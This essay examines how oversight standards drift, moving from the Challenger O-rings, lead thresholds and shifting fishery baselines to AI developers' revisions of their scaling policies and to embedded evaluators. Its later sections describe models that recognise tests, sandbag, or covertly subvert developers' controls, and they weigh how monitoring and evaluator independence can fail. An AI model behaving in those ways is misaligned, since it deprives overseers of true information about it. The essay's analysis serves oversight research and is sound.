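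The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process "the normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first saw damage to the rings as a departure from the design. They studied it, concluded that a ring with that much damage would still seal, and began to expect damage of that size. When a later flight came back with slightly worse damage, they compared it with what they now expected. Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's procedures, including the one for waivers, and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

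NASA claimed that an O-ring in the space shuttle's booster had a "safety factor of three" because it had burned only a third of the way to failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected that the rings weren't designed to burn at all, so any burning meant the design had failed.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous launch. Mulloy objected to setting new launch criteria on the eve of a flight, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The evidence for 53°F was incomplete, and by that night the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. A few months earlier, NASA could have adopted 53°F as a cautious limit until it had better tests.

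NASA's later independent authority was meant to take decisions about waivers away from programme managers. Any organisation that allows waivers can also limit their number in advance and send each one to someone who doesn't have to meet the schedule.

### A precise line in the wrong place

From 1991 to 2012, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept its level of concern for lead in a child's blood at 10 micrograms per decilitre. During that time, researchers linked levels below that to lower IQ scores. A child with a level of 9 was not safe, but the exact threshold may have reassured parents who would have worried about a vaguer warning.

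In 2012 the CDC replaced its blood lead figure with one based on national surveys, the level that only 2.5% of young children exceed. The new figure started at 5 micrograms per deciliter and was due for an update every four years, but the CDC didn't change it until 2021, when it lowered it to 3.5. Like the old figure, the new one isn't a boundary between safety and danger, but the CDC had stated in advance what evidence would change it.

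### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies face all of these problems when they set limits on their own models. In a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and states the safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases a model with that ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have followed.

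In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay the release of new models whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for their level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

One Anthropic threshold had nearly all the parts of a usable bright line. A model would cross it by succeeding at 50% of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better training methods. If a model crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. The weakness was that Anthropic's own board could change the threshold after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group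 of trustees who help oversee the company.

A footnote also ruled out the likely excuse that it would be acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous because other companies' models were.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several later changes:

- **October 2024:** Crossing the self-copying threshold would now lead to more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer require those safeguards automatically, because Anthropic no longer thought that such abilities called for them. It replaced tests specified in advance with a written argument that a model was far enough from danger. It also extended the three-month testing interval to six months, to give staff time for more thorough tests.
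- **March 2025:** Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level of risk before its models reached the level below.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the dangers in question didn't depend on a few employees stealing a model. It activated safeguards at that level the same month.

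Anthropic gave reasons for these changes and also added thresholds, including one for models that could speed up AI research. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one might have accepted every change. The promise itself remained in March 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

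### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards but moved most of the stricter future ones into those recommendations.

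Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model but can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their precautions. It has promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding.

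Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and some safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not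 possible".

Williams and Freund report that the company also argued its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause. This is a real flaw, but it comes from letting the company measure its own models. Clinical trials deal with the same problem by giving the measurements to outsiders, without making the consequences milder.

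### The critics' answer

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to trust or support Anthropic. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should be held to account for breaking a promise. thezvi adds that other developers will now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

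Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that the company will draw much less attention by admitting to high risk in a report than it would have by breaking a promise to pause.

Both positions can be true. Stopping alone may be a bad idea, as Anthropic says, and the company may still have gained trust by making a promise it could withdraw when keeping it became too expensive.

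Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, describes the company's steps as voluntary and still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

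thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. People can argue about whether six weeks counts, because thezvi didn't name a number.

### A threshold nobody can easily measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to put a number on a bright line. Under the February 2026 definition, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace typical of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July.

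The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still current in early December, gives two ways for a model to cross the threshold. The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double speed would bring about an 81-fold improvement, because it would contain two years' growth.

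The July revision also clarified that steady progress doesn't meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. If other sources of progress stopped and AI made up the whole shortfall, the speed would be unchanged, so the test would not be met. Anthropic defines the test this way because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

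The original 50% threshold was easy to check, but Anthropic decided it was in the wrong place. The new threshold is closer to the danger it is meant to detect, but two honest people could disagree about whether a model had crossed it. A company could use both kinds of threshold, with a simple test that automatically brings in outside assessors and a broader definition for those assessors to apply.

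### How developers let themselves move the line

Anthropic's earlier policies already had exceptions, which widened over time. OpenAI added an exception to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the change had drawn criticism.

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI | Consult governments and explain publicly as far as possible |
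| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, say so publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to severe risk, and remain more protective |
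| Anthropic, 2026 | No exception needed for most of the stricter future safeguards, which are now only recommendations | Publish its reasoning, with approval from its board and trust if comparisons with competitors played a major role |

Williams and Freund describe the last change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

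OpenAI's competitor exception has the most demanding conditions of any in the table, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to justify any material change within 30 days, but the companies set their own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

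That framework had its most serious test in August 2026. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, so it paused some work and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites Astra and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as signs of growing risk.

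On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards. Given suitable tools, the model could find new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

The threshold did some good, because OpenAI slowed down and admitted publicly that its model was dangerous. But rewriting the rules while a model is close to the limit makes even a stricter version look suspect, since outsiders can't tell how much the model influenced the new wording.

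### Telling a justified revision from drift

A limit that nobody can change will sometimes be wrong, as the CDC's was. Reviewers can tell a justified revision from drift by asking who decided on it, when, and whether they had stated beforehand what evidence would justify it.

Clinical trials again offer a good model. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how researchers could add or move an interim look at the data without raising the rate of false alarms. The researchers decide at the start how much of the allowed 5% false-alarm rate they may use up by each stage of the trial, and this determines the limits for any new look. They must not choose when to look based on results they have already seen.

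| Change | Who decided | When | Was the evidence stated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra look at a trial | The outside committee | Without using the results to choose the date | Yes, in a formula |
| The CDC's lead level in 2021 | A public health agency | At a planned update, though late | Yes, national survey results |
| NASA's waivers | The manager of the booster project | Just before each flight | No |
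| Anthropic's 2026 revision | Its board, after consulting its trust | Before its models reached the higher levels, by its own account | No |

Anthropic did better on timing than NASA, and it announced the change openly. Its earlier policy also specified what a competitor would have to do before Anthropic could lower its safeguards. But Anthropic didn't rely on that exception in February 2026. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

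A revision can fail this test and still be wise, because nobody can list all the relevant evidence in advance. Failing means only that outsiders can't rule out commercial pressure as the reason for the revision, so the company needs to offer them more than its own explanation. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Since April 2026, its trust has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and the reviewers have needed the trust's approval, but the board still decides on changes to the policy.

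Whoever sets a bright line can decide at the same time how it may be changed. They can name an outsider who must agree to any change, choose review dates that don't depend on how close anyone is to the limit, and list findings that would tighten or loosen it. They can also require that a looser limit apply only to the next project, so that nobody can loosen it to let a current project continue past the line.

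## Comparing with a fixed baseline

A new overseer may notice problems that the previous one had stopped seeing, but doesn't remember how things were at the start. Suppose a factory cuts its maintenance hours by 3% a year. An inspector who arrives after ten years finds about a quarter less maintenance than at the start, and may assume that amount is normal. Regular rotation can make the decline harder to see. Over 20 years the hours would fall by 46%, but each of four inspectors serving five-year terms would see a fall of only 14%.

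With a fixed baseline, all four would compare the factory with the same record from the first year.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem among fisheries scientists. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural state and measured losses from there. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started work, so it measured from a lower level. Pauly called this the "shifting baseline syndrome".

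The penny-jar experiment was about one person's standard sliding as they watched. But even if Pauly's scientists had all stayed alert for their whole careers, the profession would still have lost track of how many fish there used to be.

Later studies found similar gaps between older and younger people. In Arraial do Cabo, a Brazilian fishing town, 73% of the older fishermen who worked with beach nets recognised that one species of shark was overfished, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there.

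*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages or experience judged changes in nature. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a better state or noticed more decline. For fisheries and other natural resources, the count was 22 out of 23.

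The review counted the direction of each difference but not its size, which varied a lot. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who noticed worsening water was more than 70% lower among younger generations than older ones, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference. Every study questioned people at a single point in time. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because nearly all the places studied really were deteriorating.

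About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who live off the land or sea, so they are weaker evidence about professional overseers. Soga and Gaston point to a study of managers at British nature reserves as a possible exception. Managers who can look up old bird counts may depend less on memory.

Soga and Gaston also warn that telling people about past conditions often has a limited and short-lived effect. A history lesson in an inspector's first week probably won't be enough, so the comparison has to be part of every review.

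### Keeping the record

An organisation can set up a fixed baseline in four steps:

1. **Choose what to record.** Include some things that nobody is worried about yet, since those are the easiest to let slip. Keep raw material such as photographs, samples or test answers as well as the scores, so that a later overseer can measure it again with a better method.
2. **Store it with its date and method.** The people under review shouldn't be able to edit it.
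3. **Compare every later state with it.** Use the same method each time, and report the total change next to the latest one.
4. **Log any reset.** If the organisation replaces the baseline, it should write down the old value, the new value and the reason, and get a second signature from someone who gains nothing from the change.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, provides an example of a log of resets. NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency* lists the years in which examiners' marking can't be compared with that of earlier years, and explains why. In 2008 the scoring procedures for the arts test changed, and in 2011 pupils took the writing test on computers for the first time. Readers can see where each comparison stops and judge whether the reason was good.

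### How soon a slow change shows up

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose an overseer takes one reading per period, and readings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The true level starts at the baseline of zero and gets worse by 0.2 each period.

An overseer who uses a rolling comparison subtracts the previous reading from the new one. The difference averages 0.2, but both readings vary, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. If the overseer raises an alarm only at three of these standard deviations, the difference has to reach 4.24. The chance of that is about 1 in 470 in any period, compared with 1 in 740 if nothing were changing. It is no higher in period 100, when the level has risen by 20 times the standard deviation of a single reading.

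An overseer who measures the distance from the baseline does much better. The true level is 0.2 above the baseline in period 1, 1.0 above in period 5, and 3.0 above in period 15, when it reaches the three-standard-deviation limit.

A cumulative sum is faster still, because it uses all the readings since the trouble began and not just the latest one. After each reading, the overseer works out:

S = max(0, previous S + reading − 0.5)

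The 0.5 allowance stops small random rises from adding up. The zero stops a long run of good readings from building up a negative total that could hide a later decline. The overseer raises an alarm when S passes 5.

If we ignore chance variation, the sum stays at zero for the first two periods because the readings are below the allowance. It then rises to 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5, 3.6, 4.9 and 6.4, so the alarm comes in period 10.

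Chance variation can make an alarm come earlier or later. When the overseer compares single readings with the baseline, the first reading above 3 comes in about period 11 on average, because an unusually high reading often crosses the limit before the true level does. The cumulative sum usually passes 5 between periods 7 and 10.

Chance variation also causes false alarms. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* puts them at one in about 370 readings for a chart with limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline. An overseer who watches only for a rise gets half as many. The table gives the delay and the false alarms for each method, using a standard approximation for the cumulative sums:

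| Method | Alarm level | Period of the alarm, ignoring chance | Average periods between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the last reading | 4.24 | Never | 740 |
| Distance from the baseline | 3 | 15 | 740 |
| Cumulative sum | 3 | 8 | 120 |
| Cumulative sum | 4 | 9 | 340 |
| Cumulative sum | 5 | 10 | 930 |
| Cumulative sum | 7 | 11 | 7,000 |

At a rate of one false alarm every 930 periods, an overseer who tracks a single monthly measure would get one in 78 years, but an overseer who tracks 50 separate measures would get one about every year and a half. With those 50 measures, an alarm level of 3 would produce a false alarm every ten weeks or so, and the overseer might start ignoring alarms. Raising the level to 7 would leave almost 12 years between false alarms, but a real decline would take about one more month to show up.

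*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four standard deviations as a common alarm level. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance half the size of the change the overseer wants to catch, so half a standard deviation suits a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A smaller allowance catches smaller changes sooner but reacts more slowly to large ones.

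All of this assumes that the baseline is right. If the recorded value is half a standard deviation too low, the cumulative sum with an alarm level of 5 will give a false alarm about every 38 periods instead of every 930. A baseline taken from one reading will be off by at least that much, in one direction or the other, more than 60% of the time. With the average of 20 readings, the risk falls to about 2.5%. A baseline that is too high is in one way worse, because it delays real alarms and nobody notices.

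### Marking old papers again

The overseer's own judgment can also drift, and then even a perfect record of past scores won't help. If examiners gradually become more generous, an essay that earned a 3 ten years ago might earn a 4 today, and pupils will seem to be improving. Exam organisers can check for this by keeping old answers and asking today's examiners to mark them without seeing the old scores.

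NAEP uses an electronic system that can mix answers from an earlier test into the current examiners' work. In 2020, examiners re-marked nine-year-olds' answers from 2012 to three reading questions, with 1,000 answers per question. They gave the same score as before to 77%, 93% and 83% of the answers, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

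Two examiners marking in the same year also disagree, so those figures should be compared with the same-year agreement rate. Under NAEP's rule, agreement across the years should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between examiners in the earlier year, or within 10 points for questions with longer scales. If 23% of the scores changed, the agreement rate also wouldn't show whether examiners had become stricter or more generous, or whether the changes had cancelled out.

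The direction of drift is hard to work out because the choice of old answers to re-mark can create an appearance of drift or hide it. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows this effect. For example, any two examiners might disagree on a pass-or-fail question about a fifth of the time, whichever mark the first one gave. If an organiser re-marks 90 answers that failed and 10 that passed, about 18 fails will become passes and 2 passes will become fails. The examiners will seem more generous even though their standards haven't changed. With 50 of each, the changes would cancel out.

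The solution is to compare marks separately for each original score. The organiser takes all the answers that first earned a 2, for example, and compares today's marks for them with the marks that a second examiner gave such answers at the time. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this method detected drift well and rarely raised a false alarm, while the usual method of comparing overall averages did not work.

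The drift measured in large exams has sometimes been tiny. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises the company's research on tests that several American states used from 2016 to 2018. Examiners marked answers that experts had already scored. Mathematics marking stayed fairly steady, short English answers got slightly stricter marks, and essay marking became stricter in some respects and more lenient in others. The total effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. The study covered only three rounds of tests, so it can't rule out a larger drift over ten years. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, adjusting for differences between years changed which proficiency level some pupils reached in writing.

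Doctors have found much larger changes by re-examining old tissue. Pathologists give prostate samples a Gleason score, which is higher if the cancer looks more aggressive under a microscope. *Low-risk prostate lesions*, a review of research on the mildest of these cancers, describes a study in which two pathologists rescored 23 biopsies they had first scored about ten years earlier, this time without seeing their old scores. They raised 8 of the scores and lowered 2. Because the same two people did both readings, the changes can't have come from a stricter newcomer.

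The sample was small, but a larger study had a similar result. One specialist re-examined 454 biopsies that had been scored 6 in the early 1990s, and raised the scores of 171 (38%) and lowered those of 22.

Drift like this can make treatment look better than it is. If pathologists start giving a 7 to the worst of the old 6s, the patients left in the lower group are healthier on average. The patients who move up are probably healthier than most of the old 7s, so average survival improves in both groups even if nobody lives any longer. A hospital that had kept only the scores, and not the slides, could not discover this.

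### Comparing a new AI model with an old one

An AI developer may approve a new model because it is no worse than the one it replaces. This is a rolling comparison, so risk can add up over many releases.

Suppose a model helps with 2% of a set of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the rate rises by half a percentage point with each new release. Each rise is less than one standard error, so the developer could in good faith attribute it to chance every time. After eight new releases, the rate would be 6%. That is more than four standard errors above the first model's rate, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

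The failure rate can also stay the same while the danger grows. A model that helps with 2% of dangerous requests can do more harm if it knows more about biology or can break into better-defended computers. The baseline therefore needs to record what the old model could do as well as how often it misbehaved.

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI), partly addresses this problem. It lets a developer skip parts of the full risk assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests of ability, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no good reason to expect new kinds of danger.

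A model that reached the market after the code's publication can serve as the reference only if it went through the full assessment itself. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled an older one can't become the reference for the next, so a developer can't build a long chain of models that are each only slightly worse than the last.

The rule has some weak spots. Models already on the market when the code came out can serve as references without a full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks unacceptable. A developer can also move to a newer reference model after each full assessment. These weak spots matter because a model that counts as similarly safe doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

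The code also requires a log of changes to a developer's safety rules. Every update needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of this part of the code.

#### Frozen tests and retained models

A developer can freeze a test set, keeping the same questions, instructions and marking rules for every model. This shows how far models have moved on the questions people thought of when the test was written. The developer can also keep an old model in working order and run new tests on it, including questions nobody had thought of when it came out.

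A developer that retains an old model should also keep its original settings and tools. The old model may do much better with current software than it did at release, and a new model will then seem like a smaller improvement. The developer should run the old model with both its original setup and the current one, and record both results.

If another AI model marks the answers, replacing that marker can make the models under test appear to have changed. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same problem arises with automated marking, even when the new marker is an improved version of the old one. The developer can keep the old answers and have the new marker score them again, as exam organisers do.

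Frozen tests can become less useful for several reasons. Some become too easy, as happened to Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge. Once two models score 99%, the test can't show which is more capable. Before that happens, the developer should introduce a harder test and run it on both the retained model and the new one, so that scores on the old and new tests can be related.

Test questions can also leak into the data used to train later models. A model might then learn to refuse the exact dangerous requests in the test while helping with similar ones. To check, the developer can write fresh requests of the same kind and difficulty. If the old model does equally well on both sets but the new model does much better on the original requests than on the fresh ones, a leak is the likely reason. Keeping the test secret helps, but even a secret test loses its value if staff keep adjusting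 models until they pass it.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. If newer models are better at this than older ones, a frozen test may show steady improvement while behaviour in ordinary use stays the same or gets worse. Models are especially likely to recognise old tests, because their style may be familiar from published examples. The EU code lists a model's ability to detect evaluation as a possible source of risk. Developers following the code must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

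Sandbagging would undermine the code's comparison, because a low score counts as evidence that a new model is safe. A developer can compare test results with records of how each model behaved in real use, or build tests from ordinary tasks that are harder to recognise as tests. Neither method guarantees that the model can't distinguish a test from real use, so a good result on a frozen test is weaker evidence than a bad one.

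### When the old standard was wrong

A fixed baseline may be a poor standard. Medical knowledge improves, tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, and an organisation that treats every departure from its first year as a decline will resist useful changes. Pathologists who gave more prostate samples a Gleason score of 7 in 2000 than in 1990 may have become better at recognising dangerous cancers.

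The oldest record may also describe a state that had already deteriorated. A fisheries scientist who found the first stock survey, from 1950, would still know little about the sea before heavy fishing.

A baseline is a record and doesn't have to be a target. It shows people how far things have moved, which they might otherwise never notice, and they can then decide whether the movement was good.

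Prostate grading shows the difference between a reset and drift. The two studies of old samples described above finished their second readings by 2004. Specialists formally revised the definitions in 2005 and agreed on a new system of five grade groups in 2014, according to *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy*. Researchers can allow for a revision that has a date and published rules, and they can regrade old slides under the new system, but the earlier, unannounced shift is much harder to allow for.

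When an organisation resets its baseline, it should measure the same cases under both the old and new standards for a while, so that later overseers can convert between them. It should also keep a running total of how much the resets have changed the result. A company that resets its baseline every year has gone back to a rolling comparison, even if each reset has a sensible reason and two signatures.

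## Rotating and reviewing the overseers of AI systems

A record of how an old AI model behaved is useful only if someone compares new models with it. At an AI company, the overseer making that comparison may be an outside evaluator working in its offices, a person who approves each step an AI takes, or a second AI model that checks the first one's work. Researchers have hardly studied how prolonged familiarity affects any of these overseers, so the case for rotating them depends largely on comparisons with auditors and inspectors.

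### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Testing the model alone also can't reveal the many risks that depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

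An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access on a continuing basis and compared it to the way supervisors work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. By mid-November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

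| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Six staff |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models and their safeguards | At least $1 billion expected from each side over five years |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
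| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in a large training run, then OpenAI's monitoring | Two assessments |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | A team of researchers |

METR is a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October. Anthropic has given METR's staff laptops, desks and many of the internal tools that its own risk teams use. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

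OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, states that the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

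According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks their access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

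Through conversations and internal messages, an evaluator would learn which explanations to distrust. An evaluator who sees only the documents OpenAI selects may stay at the company for years and still know as little about it as a newcomer.

### Rules about independence

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter lists five conditions:

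- Evaluators are independent of the company and control what they write.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- They are protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions are unwelcome.
- Their access matches that of the company's own senior risk staff.

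None of the five items on the signatories' list sets a term limit, a cooling-off period or a rotation schedule. The signatories call the list incomplete, and in 2026 they faced a more basic problem, because most evaluators still had too little access to become familiar with what they were evaluating.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cool off period can stop an evaluator from moving straight into a job at the company they assess, but it doesn't limit how long they can keep assessing it.

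*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommends cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. It also recommends disclosing financial ties and standardizing contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification. The highest level would need evaluators who stay, or at least hand over to one another without a gap, which makes it harder to avoid the question of how long evaluators should serve.

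Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also borrows from auditing. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to verify or disprove in public reports. For OpenAI, one such claim is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Specific written claims help later evaluators as well as the public, because a new evaluator can test the same claim against new evidence, which would not be possible with an assessment that "things look broadly fine."

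Accenture's role at Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the Forum's first condition, that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that it was setting up a joint business group with Accenture, that Accenture would train about 30,000 staff on Anthropic's model Claude, and that Anthropic would become one of Accenture's select strategic partners. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presented the same firm as an independent evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation work, which gives some separation, but Arthur Andersen had a similar mix of work at Waste Management. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

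### Social ties, careers and access

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

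The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is more concerned about money and careers. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities that support many evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also faced criticism for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk.

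Because of these ties, rotating individual evaluators might achieve little, as a replacement may have the same friends, funders and hopes of a job. Someone with a fresh perspective may have to come from a different profession, such as banking supervision or aviation safety, and would then need much longer to learn about AI. These ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding.

The Forum also has a longer standard for evaluations, AEF-1, whose checklist of possible conflicts has a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company or have a job offer from it. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company. METR disclosed the talks but could still answer "No"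 to the question about current employment. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

An evaluator's reliance on companies for access to their models creates a subtler conflict of interest. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator that loses access can no longer do the work its funders support and its staff joined to do. The prospect of keeping access could therefore influence METR much as future fees can influence an audit firm, and a review of METR's finances would not reveal that influence.

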